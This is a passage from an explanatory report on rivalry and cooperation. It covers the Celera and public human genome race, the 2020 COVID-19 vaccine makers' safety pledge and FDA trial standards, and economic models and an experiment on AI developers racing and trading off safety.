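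Smaglik (2000) reported the terms in *Nature* that December. Publicly funded scientists could download up to a million letters without a formal agreement. Company users had to sign one, promising not to commercialise their results or pass the data on. Sulston adds that the academic limit was weekly, and that anyone who wanted more needed a senior colleague to guarantee that the data would not be shared. At a million letters a week, downloading Celera's 2.9 billion would have taken about 56 years.

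The limit hardly affected a biologist studying one gene but mattered much more to people who compare whole genomes. The ban on redistribution kept Celera's sequence out of the free databases they relied on. Sulston thought a public sequencing laboratory could not even look at the data without risking a lawsuit. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, thought restricted publication was better than none. Russo reports in *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd* that Kennedy later called the arrangement "an aberration" but would not rule out repeating it.

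The public project's members had agreed in September to move their paper to *Nature* if *Science* conceded too much. The Sanger Centre wanted to move at once, but its American partners waited to see the exact wording because they were wary of seeming to attack an American company. The project sent its paper to *Nature* on 7 December, and the two journals kept to the plan to publish in the same week.

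The promise to stop criticising each other lasted less than eight months. Before the papers came out, Eric Lander briefed American reporters on the failings he saw in Celera's paper, and Sulston did the same in London. Venter dismissed the complaints as sour grapes.

### Was Celera's genome its own?

Celera had originally planned on 10X coverage. *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), its paper in *Science*, reported 5.11X coverage from Celera's own reads. Celera also cut the public project's sequence into 550-letter pieces and added them to its data, counting them as another 2.9X. It produced two assemblies from the combined data. The first was made by software that put the whole genome together at once. For the second, which Celera used to analyse the genes, it first sorted the data by region using the public project's clones and maps. Celera did not publish an assembly of its own reads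 alone.

In March 2002 Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public project, challenged the paper in *On the sequencing of the human genome*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They objected to how Celera had cut up the public data. Random reads at 2X coverage miss about 14 percent of the letters, but Celera's pieces were evenly spaced, each overlapping the next by half, so they left no gaps within the stretches they came from. A computer could follow the overlaps and rebuild much of what the public laboratories had already assembled.

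Waterston and his colleagues tested this on chromosome 22, which the public project had already finished. They cut up its sequence in different ways and reassembled it. With evenly spaced pieces at 2X, half the sequence lay in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters, compared with about 2,000 for random pieces at 2X and 11,000 for random pieces at 5X. They argued that, in its paper, Celera had neither tested its method nor produced an independent genome, but they did not conclude that the method was unworkable.

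Celera's reply, *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* by Myers, Sutton and colleagues, appeared two weeks later. The paper said the company had started from 677,708 separate fragments, not from an assembled genome that it had cut up. Most of the data was in fragments of 6,000 to 8,000 letters, and the fragments gave Celera no overall order. By its account, the order came from its own 27 million reads, which it had taken in pairs a known distance apart.

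Celera also repeated the chromosome 22 test under harder conditions. When the software accepted only perfect overlaps, half the chromosome was in stretches of at least 2.5 million letters. When it allowed for the errors found in real draft data, that minimum length fell to 256,000 letters. It fell to 20,400 when the software also processed the public data for the rest of the genome, which contains about 100 times as many copies of each repeat.

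This is a good answer on long-range order, which the public fragments could not have supplied. Half of Celera's sequence was in ordered groups of fragments more than 3.56 million letters long, compared with 270,000 for the public draft. The answer is weaker on whether Celera's assembly was independent of the public project. Sulston concedes that cutting up the public data destroyed some of its assembly information, but says enough survived to help over short distances. Celera had also used public sequence directly to fill gaps and public maps to place its fragments on the chromosomes, which Sulston says nobody disputed.

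The most useful evidence came in 2004, after another exchange in PNAS in March 2003. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, by Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, described an assembly that Celera had made in December 2001 with improved software. It used Celera's reads plus 104,000 pairs of public reads from the ends of clones. The assembly contained 92.7 percent of the letters in the nearly finished public sequence, and 97 percent of its contents were in the right order and orientation. It also had more than 200,000 gaps.

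Venter told Holding (2004), in *Celera defends human sequence*, that he hoped the result would end "all this whining". Waterston told her that it would have been good to have the information three years earlier, and that the sequence still had "lots of holes". Celera had shown that its method could produce a good draft of a human genome with little help. But this draft was not the one it had published in 2001, and the best way to check it was against the sequence that the public laboratories had since finished.

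### Finishing the sequence

In February 2001 only the public project was finishing its sequence, as the Sanger Institute's *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain* noted. About 35 percent of that sequence had reached the finished standard. The two teams had celebrated together, but Celera had moved on to the mouse genome, leaving most of the slow work that remained to the public project.

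Maynard Olson worried that the celebrations would make it harder to finish the sequence. He wrote in *Nature* that each new announcement sapped the morale of people who still had to do work that newspapers had reported as finished. Sulston replied that the finishers at the Sanger Centre and their funder, the Wellcome Trust, were fully committed, and that he would not have stepped down as director if the money had been in doubt. The truce also left in place the standard the laboratories had agreed in Bermuda in 1997, and there were still gaps in the regions they had undertaken to finish.

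The public project declared the genome complete in April 2003, the fiftieth anniversary of the paper describing DNA's double helix. It was not the last such announcement:

| Milestone | Share of the genome | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Public draft, February 2001 | 92% of the gene-rich part | About 150,000 |
| "Completion", April 2003 | 99% of the gene-rich part | Fewer than 400 |
| Paper in *Nature*, October 2004 | 99% of the gene-rich part | 341 |
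| Gapless sequence, 2022 | All of it except the Y chromosome | None |

The 2003 sequence met the agreed limit of one error per 10,000 letters. It had far fewer gaps than the 1997 rules allowed, about one per seven million letters instead of one per 250,000. The 2004 paper put the error rate at about one per 100,000. Those claims were sound, but the 99 percent figure referred to euchromatin, the part of the genome that contains nearly all the genes. The project had left out most of the rest, which consists largely of dense repeats, because the technology of the time could not sequence it reliably.

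The figure is lower for the whole genome. The Harvard geneticist George Church put the project's result at 93 percent, according to Perkel's *Who wants the X Prize*. This is consistent with the later numbers, since the 2004 paper reported 2.85 billion letters and the gapless sequence has about 3.05 billion.

Closing the remaining gaps took until 2022 and required different sequencing machines, some of which could read more than 100,000 letters at a time, enough to span many of the repeats that earlier machines could not. An international group, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, used cells whose two copies of each chromosome were almost identical, so it did not have to separate two versions of every repeat. It added nearly 200 million letters to the sequence. The cells had no Y chromosome, but the consortium published a complete Y chromosome sequence in 2023.

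### What Celera's restrictions cost

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams used the race to study what happens when a company restricts access to a discovery. By 2001 Celera had sequenced nearly 1,700 genes that were not yet in the public data. Researchers could use them only on Celera's terms until the public project sequenced the same genes, which it did by the end of 2003. Williams compared these genes with others that had been public from the start. For each gene, she counted publications linking it to a human trait or disease and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it.

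Celera's genes did worse on both measures. By 2009, about 3 percent of them were used in a diagnostic test, compared with about 5 percent of the genes the public project had sequenced in 2001. Williams estimated, using a range of statistical methods, that Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent. The restrictions lasted two years at most, but research and product development on these genes still lagged several years later.

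Celera's genes might have been less interesting, in which case researchers would have neglected them anyway. NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* explains that which side sequenced a gene first depended on the two sides' different approaches. This makes the comparison fairer, but not equivalent to a random experiment. Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became public, which fixed differences between genes cannot explain.

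The estimate compares what happened to Celera's genes with what would have happened if they had always been public, so it leaves out any benefit from Celera sequencing them sooner. It also covers only a small share of human genes, because the public project had already released most of the others. The loss could have been much greater if the two sides had merged their data in December 1999 and given Celera the five years of exclusive commercial rights it reportedly wanted.

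Agres reports in *Dueling Databases* that Celera made hundreds of millions of dollars by selling access to its database. The company had put its human assemblies in GenBank by 2004, and in 2005 it ended the subscriptions and released the rest of its human, mouse and rat sequence there. Collins said it would be surprising if any company now built a business on selling that kind of data.

### Credit for data that are already public

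Open data also caused a problem unrelated to Celera, because when a laboratory released its sequence every day, others could analyse it and publish first. Collins complained that people who had sequenced none of an organism's genome were publishing papers describing it, some without saying where the data came from.

In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust brought about 40 people to Fort Lauderdale, Florida, to discuss this, including scientists who produced or used sequence data, journal editors and people who ran the databases. The participants reaffirmed that large sequencing projects should release their data before publication, and wanted to extend the principle to other "community resource projects", meaning those set up mainly to produce data for everyone. The resulting agreement made funders responsible for supporting the projects, producers for releasing data quickly and publishing a description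 of their plans, and users for citing the source and respecting the producers' interest in publishing the first full analysis.

That last part relied on courtesy. NIH's existing policy had barred other researchers from publishing large-scale analyses of a genome before its producers did. *Revisiting Bermuda* (Powledge, 2003) reports that the draft policy that followed the meeting dropped this restriction, on the grounds that the benefits of immediate release were worth the risk that some people would behave badly. Sean Eddy, who attended, argued that the rules should apply only where funders had concentrated their money in a few very large centres. A small laboratory that has sequenced only one genome has much more to lose if someone else publishes first.

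### Did competition bring the draft forward?

Moore writes in *Let the debate begin* that Celera's arrival forced governments and the Wellcome Trust to divert "streams of cash" into the race. The public project also adopted its draft strategy because of Celera, so researchers had most of the sequence in usable form sooner than they would have under the old plan.

It is less clear that the race brought the finished genome sooner. Sulston thinks it made little or no difference to the 2003 date. The Sanger Centre had funding from 1996 to finish a sixth of the genome by 2002, and had done so by May 2001 despite the disruption caused by the draft. He argues that friendly rivalry would have been enough to make the other large centres keep up. But by then the Wellcome Trust had doubled the Sanger Centre's share of the work in response to Celera, so the centre's progress is poor evidence of what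 would have happened without the company.

The draft also delayed some of the finishing. Waterston had expected the old plan to finish about half the genome by the end of 2000, but the draft published soon after that date was about a third finished. Phil Green, who had opposed the draft strategy, wrote in PNAS that the competition had produced "widespread misinformation, exaggerated claims and a compromised product" (quoted in Weitzman 2002, *Quick to respond*). Later finishing work repaired the sequence, so the lasting harm was probably small. The competition most likely delivered a rough genome at least a year earlier and a finished one at about the same time or somewhat sooner.

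### What the truce changed

The truce did not end the rivalry. Within months, the rivals were competing over the mouse genome. In October 2000, three companies, six NIH institutes and the Wellcome Trust formed a consortium to sequence it and release the data freely. Celera got ahead of the consortium, announcing a draft with 5X coverage in July 2001, when the consortium's latest reported draft had 3X. Venter called for an end to public funding of mouse genome sequencing, as he had for the human genome, again without success.

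The truce also came too late to affect how carefully anyone sequenced the human genome. Celera had done most of its sequencing before the first meeting over pizza, and the public project had chosen speed over a finished sequence more than a year earlier. The truce mainly changed the publicity, by keeping either side from declaring victory alone. It may also have protected the public project's funding, since a solo victory for Celera would have made it harder to justify another three years of taxpayer funding. That benefit is hard to confirm, because the Wellcome Trust was going to pay for its share regardless.

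Open data did more to limit what Celera could win, and had been doing so since before the company existed, because nobody could sell exclusive access to what the public project had already released. Customers still paid for what Celera's database added to the free data, but daily release reduced that advantage, and the scientists who finished the sequence after the publicity had faded removed most of what was left.

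## 2020: vaccine makers agree on the evidence needed before approval

In September 2020, the chief executives of nine companies developing COVID-19 vaccines promised not to seek approval until a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and worked. None of the companies had results from such a trial yet. Unlike the genome truce, which was about credit, this agreement was about safety. Meanwhile, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was setting more exact requirements, and it could turn down a vaccine whatever the companies had promised.

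### Pressure to approve early

By late September COVID-19 had caused more than 30 million known cases and 900,000 deaths. Governments were paying for vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Morrison Foerster's *FDA Establishes Clear Requirements for COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) lists US awards of $456 million to Johnson & Johnson, up to $483 million to Moderna and up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca. In return, AstraZeneca agreed to make at least 300 million doses available to the United States, the first possibly in October.

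On 11 August Russia registered the Sputnik V vaccine before its large trial had produced results. The US presidential election was due on 3 November, and Donald Trump wanted a vaccine before then.

Two earlier emergency authorisations gave reason to doubt that the FDA would resist political pressure. In March it had authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 patients, and in June it withdrew the authorisation because the drug did not work and might be unsafe. On 23 August, the day before the Republican convention, the White House called a press conference to promote the FDA's emergency authorisation of blood plasma from recovered patients. Stephen Hahn, the head of the FDA, badly overstated the evidence for plasma and later apologised. This account comes from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led panel of the House of Representatives, which concluded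 in 2022 that the White House had put improper pressure on the FDA.

### What a trial had to show

Companies first test a vaccine on small groups, mainly to find a suitable dose and look for common side effects. A Phase 3 trial then tests whether it prevents disease. Researchers give thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, at random, and neither the volunteers nor the researchers know who got which. They then wait for people to fall ill in the ordinary course of life. If the two groups are the same size, then roughly:

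efficacy = 1 − (cases in the vaccine group ÷ cases in the placebo group)

For example, 50 cases among vaccinated people and 100 in the placebo group would mean an efficacy of 50 percent. The FDA set that minimum in June 2020, in guidance it reprinted that October in *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020). A weaker vaccine could reach 50 percent by luck, so the agency also required the bottom of the confidence interval, the range of efficacy values reasonably consistent with the data, to be above 30 percent.

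The same test applied if a company looked at its results before the trial ended. Chance has a larger effect when there are fewer cases, so a vaccine has to show higher efficacy to pass. The table gives the efficacy that the vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech had to show at several points in the trial, according to *Science* and, for 92 cases, Castaneda. The last column is calculated from the formula.

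| Total cases | Efficacy needed | Most cases allowed in the vaccine group |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 76.9% | 6 |
| 92 | 62.7% | 25 |
| 120 | 58.8% | 35 |
| 164 (end of trial) | 52.3% | 53 |

### The pledge of 8 September

The chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi signed the pledge. A week earlier, seven drug company heads had published an open letter about political considerations in vaccine approval, Dyer reported in the BMJ (*Covid-19*). The pledge was meant to reassure the public that the companies would not give in to pressure from the Trump administration, according to KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers Band Together For Safety Pledge* (2020).

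The main commitment in Pfizer's *COVID-19 Vaccine Maker Pledge* was to apply for approval or emergency use only after a Phase 3 trial had demonstrated safety and efficacy and met the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA. The other promises were more general, such as putting the safety of vaccinated people first. The pledge did not specify an efficacy figure, a length of follow-up or a penalty for breaking it.

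The companies can be criticised for promising to follow rules that already applied to them. In the pledge, they described their commitments as "consistent with existing standards and practices". The FDA had already said in its June guidance that emergency authorisation might be appropriate once studies had demonstrated a vaccine's safety and effectiveness.

However, that guidance was not law, and the statute on emergency use requires less. The FDA has to find it reasonable to believe that a product "may be effective", that its benefits outweigh its risks and that there is no adequate approved alternative. The agency had authorised hydroxychloroquine under the same statute. If it had given in to pressure and dropped its guidance, it could probably have authorised a vaccine on weaker evidence without breaking the law. The pledge would then have mattered, because the companies had promised not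 to apply on such evidence. The FDA kept its guidance, so nobody knows whether all nine companies would have kept their promise.

### Two months of follow-up

The pledge did not mention the most contested requirement. The FDA wanted companies to follow participants for a median of at least two months after their final dose, which meant that at least half of them had to reach two months. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020), Philip Krause and Marion Gruber, two of the FDA's senior vaccine officials, wrote that side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks, so two months would allow time to notice and evaluate them. It would also give an early indication of whether protection was fading, because some of the first antibodies peak two to four weeks after vaccination.

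Two months was already a compromise made because of the emergency. The FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data before it fully licenses a vaccine, and the World Health Organization asked for three months of efficacy data in its draft rules for emergency use. But Krause and Gruber thought that anything shorter than two months could destroy the scientific credibility of an authorisation.

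The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) also asked for at least a month of safety data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people. It generally expected at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group. Researchers needed these cases for comparison because some experimental vaccines against related viruses had made disease worse in animals.

By September it was clear that the two-month rule would prevent an authorisation before the election. The FDA sent its draft guidance to the White House. Hahn later told the Select Subcommittee that chief of staff Mark Meadows and others there had objected to the length of follow-up. On 23 September Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said he might not approve it. Hahn resisted changing it because he thought the press would find out and people would trust the vaccines less.

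On 6 October the FDA published the two-month standard anyway, in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside advisers. Hahn had told the White House the papers were coming but had not asked for permission. Later that day Meadows called to say the formal guidance was approved. KUNC's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020) includes a different account from two administration officials, who said that nobody had blocked the guidance and that it had simply gone through review.

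Drug companies supported the standards, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry Backs Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization* (2020). That support and the pledge a month earlier may have made it harder for the White House to argue that the FDA was holding the companies back. But the Select Subcommittee's summary of the dispute credits Hahn and his staff and does not mention the pledge.

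### Pfizer gives up its first look

Pfizer and BioNTech had a good chance of reporting first. They planned to have an outside committee examine their results after 32 cases, while several rivals planned to wait for about 50. Ugur Sahin, the head of BioNTech, told *Science* that the companies had assumed infections would accumulate slowly. He thought waiting would be a mistake if the vaccine looked excellent at 32 cases and the next 30 might take months. The FDA strongly recommended a later first look, and some outside experts thought 32 cases was too few.

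The pledge allowed this early look, because the data would have come from a Phase 3 trial. On 29 September, three weeks after signing it, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, was still saying that results might come by late October.

The companies changed their plan in October, when cases in the trial rose from one or two a day to ten or more. They could now expect to reach 62 cases soon after 32, so following the FDA's advice, which had not changed, would delay them much less than before. Waiting would also lower the efficacy they had to show and make a vaccine with an efficacy near 50 percent less likely to fail by chance.

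Pfizer paused its testing of participants' samples during the talks on changing the plan (Fortune, 2020). *Science* explains that the companies stored nasal swabs untested so that they could not confirm a 32nd case. Under the old plan, they would have had to report that result to the FDA and perhaps to investors. The FDA approved the change on 3 November, election day. By 8 November, testing the stored and newly collected swabs had brought the total to 94 cases.

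The next day Pfizer (2020) announced that the vaccine was more than 90 percent effective. By the formula above, no more than 8 of the 94 cases can have been in the vaccine group, whereas the test at 92 cases allowed up to 25. A vaccine this effective would very likely have passed at 32 cases too, but nobody outside the committee could have known that in October.

Trump accused Pfizer, the FDA and the Democrats of holding back the news until after the election. The companies denied it, and *Science* found no evidence for it. The House Judiciary Committee (2025) raised the accusation again in a letter to Philip Dormitzer, a former Pfizer scientist who had moved to GSK. GSK had told the committee that, according to Dormitzer, three senior Pfizer researchers were involved in deliberately slowing the trial. Dormitzer called the idea that he and his colleagues had tried to stop Trump's re-election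 a "false conspiracy theory", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Pfizer Doctor Tells Congress He Didn't Delay Covid Shot Data* (2025).

Leaving the swabs untested may well have delayed the news, but probably not the vaccine. The two months of follow-up ran from each participant's second dose, so faster testing would not have shortened it. Bourla had said on 16 October that the companies could not apply before the third week of November, even if they knew by the end of October that the vaccine worked. They applied on 20 November, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December.

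### Why the companies could agree

A safety requirement changes what a company has to do to win, whereas the other agreements mostly divided a prize or decided who had won it. In the earlier calculation, a team that skipped some checks had a better chance of winning. If a regulator rejects any application that lacks those checks, a team gains nothing by skipping them, even when the winner takes everything. Proposals to require safety evidence from AI developers rely on the same mechanism. A requirement covers only what it specifies, so Pfizer could still compete over how early to look at its data.

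The mechanism depended on the FDA's power to refuse approval. It would have worked without the pledge as long as the agency held firm, and the pledge was a backup in case it didn't. The only reason the companies gave for the pledge was public confidence in the vaccines, but their commercial position probably made it easier to sign.

The market had room for more than one vaccine. Pfizer and BioNTech expected to make up to 1.3 billion doses in 2021, enough to give two doses each to 650 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population. Moderna reported its result a week after Pfizer, with 90 cases in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group, according to CenterWatch's *Rules of Vaccine Approval May Be Changing*. The FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine a week after Pfizer's. Government funding and advance orders had also reduced what a company stood to lose by coming second.

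A bad vaccine, on the other hand, could have hurt every company. Krause and Gruber warned that confidence in all vaccines was at stake, so a careful company could still lose customers because of a careless rival. Each company therefore had a reason to want the others to wait too. The makers of Sputnik V had not signed the pledge and were outside the FDA's reach, so neither the pledge nor the FDA could stop Russia from approving a vaccine first.

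The FDA later dropped the 50 percent minimum and instead asked companies to justify their efficacy figures, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*. In 2025 it tightened its requirements, asking for large placebo-controlled trials in healthy people aged 50 to 64. Pfizer and BioNTech started one but closed enrolment in March 2026 because too few people had joined to produce the necessary data, according to Cyprus Mail's *Pfizer, BioNTech halt US COVID vaccine study after recruitment struggles* (2026).

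## 2013 to 2026: models and measurements of racing pressure

In the earlier calculation with a prize of 100 units, a team that cut corners lost 5 units and did no harm to its rival. Since 2013, researchers have modelled a worse case, in which one AI developer's accident ruins all of them. In these models, the shared danger often fails to make developers more careful.

### The first model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be very powerful. In their model, set out in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*, each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

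score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the most capable team leads the second by Δ. The leader wins, and its level of safety is:

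leader's safety = Δ ÷ *e* (or 1, if the result is greater than 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so there is a 75 percent chance of disaster. If the leader took any more care, the second team would do better by overtaking than by letting the leader win. To overtake at the leader's current level of safety, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05, which would give it a 5 percent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 25 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.2. Both options are worth 0.05.

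Halving the enmity to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety to 0.5, and at 0.2 the leader can be completely safe. A bigger lead also increases safety, so a race is most dangerous when it is close and the teams hate losing to each other.

The danger can increase when teams know more about their capabilities. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. Each team is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1.

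| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

When a team does not know where it stands, a small cut in safety only slightly improves its chance of winning. If it knows that its rival is almost level, the same cut can decide the race, and the rival has the same temptation. A leader that knows the gap is large can be more careful, but in these examples this does not offset the extra danger in close races. The last column also shows that if teams already know their own capabilities, telling them about each other's can reduce the danger when enmity is low.

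With an enmity of 1 and no information, going from two teams to five also raises the chance of disaster, from 50 to 80 percent.

Each team in this model makes a single choice, and then the race ends. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a race with a fixed number of steps, a small benefit at each step and a large prize at the end. Careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones but may lose everything they have gained. The simulated developers tend to copy whichever strategy is most successful at the time.

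The racers' behaviour depends largely on how long the race is. In one set of examples, the prize is worth 10,000 units and each step earns 4. If the race has 100 steps, the prize adds 100 units a step, and careless strategies take over unless the risk of a ruinous setback is above about 78 percent. If it has a million steps, the prize adds only 0.01 units a step, so there is little to gain by rushing, and careful strategies can win even at lower risks.

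In the short race, when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, developers would do better on average if all of them were careful, but carelessness still spreads.

### When two firms can hold back

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Several AI company leaders called for it in September 2026. That month, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would adopt pacing voluntarily.

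In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a complete stop to a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparedness, rises steadily whatever the firms do. A disaster can happen at any time, but only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. If that firm stops, the danger lasts until the threshold reaches the level of its existing technology.

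Three numbers describe the firms' situation. The first, *g*, is how fast safety advances as a fraction of a firm's top speed. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh then summarise the danger of racing as a single rate, the effective hazard. They look for equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that neither firm can gain by abandoning on its own:

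- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

In one example, safety advances at half a firm's top speed, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard, 0.9, lies between them. If the firms start level at the threshold, each can expect 0.40 times its current rate of profit from pacing and 0.345 times from racing, so both would rather pace. But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does better by racing too, because slowing down would give it only a short period of safety and make it fall behind.

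An agreement would be most useful in this middle range, where it only has to change what each firm expects the other to do. Below the lower cutoff, at least one firm would want to break the agreement. The cutoffs are (1 − *g*)β apart, so the range is wider when one firm's progress does more damage to the other's profits.

Pacing also has to start early enough. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is slightly ahead waits for its rival to catch up, and then both advance with the threshold. If their capabilities are already far above the threshold, waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave them in danger for too long, so they keep racing. Faster safety progress, more patience and a higher risk of disaster all make pacing easier to sustain.

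Pacing is harder to sustain when progress is hidden. Suppose a firm can see its rival's technology only after a delay, because companies build models internally before releasing them. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if both race afterwards. In the example above, with a constant hazard of 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, secretly racing is worth 0.377 if the rival finds out after a quarter of a time unit, which is less than the 0.40 from pacing. If the rival takes a whole unit to find out, secretly racing is worth 0.410 and pacing breaks down. Secretly racing becomes the better choice once the delay exceeds about 0.6 units, though the model's units do not correspond to months or years.

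Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, track their internal work. Armstrong and colleagues found that information can be dangerous, but each team in their 2013 model makes only one choice. A team can learn that the race is close, but it cannot use that information to enforce restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, so they are less likely to cheat if their rivals can see it. Disclosure among real AI developers could have both effects. It is more likely to help if they have already agreed to hold back and can react quickly to a rival that doesn't.

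Both firms in the model have a known safety threshold, which real developers lack. The model also leaves out harm to the public that the firms do not bear themselves. If they cared about that harm, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### The prize and the shared danger

A lab may race because getting ahead helps it win a prize, or because others bear much of the danger it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) tries to separate these two motives. Its model runs from the Automated Coder, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to top-expert-dominating AI, which surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates between these milestones because AI helps with AI research.

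Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. If a lab goes more slowly, safety research has longer to accumulate before the most dangerous systems arrive. A month's delay is therefore worth something to the lab, but the delay also has costs. Gan calls the smallest reduction in danger that would make a month's delay worthwhile the lab's hurdle:

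racing lab's hurdle = *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the loss from waiting, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning and is 7.5 percent a month. The prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, π, is half. The formula multiplies the loss from waiting by *N* because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger it adds.

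The first part of the hurdle is 0.75 percent a month and the second is 7.5 percent, about 8.3 percent in total. Under a rule that sets the same pace for every lab, the hurdle is 0.25 percent. The labs would all arrive together, so no lab could improve its odds by hurrying, and the rule would account for the whole danger. The table shows how the rule changes the outcome.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Time between the milestones | Chance of catastrophe |
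|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three separate labs, with speed no help in winning the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the number of labs are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, and set the model's contest sensitivity to produce that result. Other assumptions include the growth rate of computing power and an end to the danger at the second milestone. Gan calls the numbers illustrative. The 69 months is the model's result and depends on these inputs.

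In Gan's model, the share of the danger that comes from the contest between labs depends on which of two motives is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement under a common rule. If the labs first take full account of the danger their own research adds, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders.

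The average falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. If that chance is below about 12 percent, the model cannot explain why labs would spend half their computing power on capability, however much the prize rewards speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent, but argues that it should be higher at full speed. The split between the two motives is therefore much less certain than the first result suggests. The model is still useful for explaining how the motives reinforce each other, since a lab that ignores most of the danger will take more risks for the same prize.

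A common rule has its full effect only if it binds everyone. If one lab alone cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals keep theirs at 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent. Gan applies a similar argument to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race because each lab still gains as much as before by going faster.

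The accord could make the race less dangerous, however, if it led labs to do more safety research. Gan estimates the effect of every lab raising the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent. Racing labs would also raise the share used for capabilities from 50 to 75 percent, because better protection makes delay less valuable. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if labs devoted the same share to safety under a common rule. The vaccine makers could not offset the FDA's requirements by moving faster, because they could not sell a vaccine without the required evidence.

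Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set if they published every capability finding immediately. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each lab's research would also advance every lab's AI, so each would bear the full danger it added. Real publication would be slower and less complete. It would also help foreign rivals, much as the genome project's daily data release helped Celera, but Gan leaves out this effect. The model treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it also leaves out the danger that other people could misuse the published findings.

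### What people do in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han studied how people behave in a race like the ones in these models. They recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved a player forward one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

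The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split them. But anyone who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. They had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People whose maximum risk was 90 percent were no more careful than those whose maximum was 60 percent (the difference was 0.03 standard deviations). People's scores on a separate test of risk appetite did not predict their choices either.

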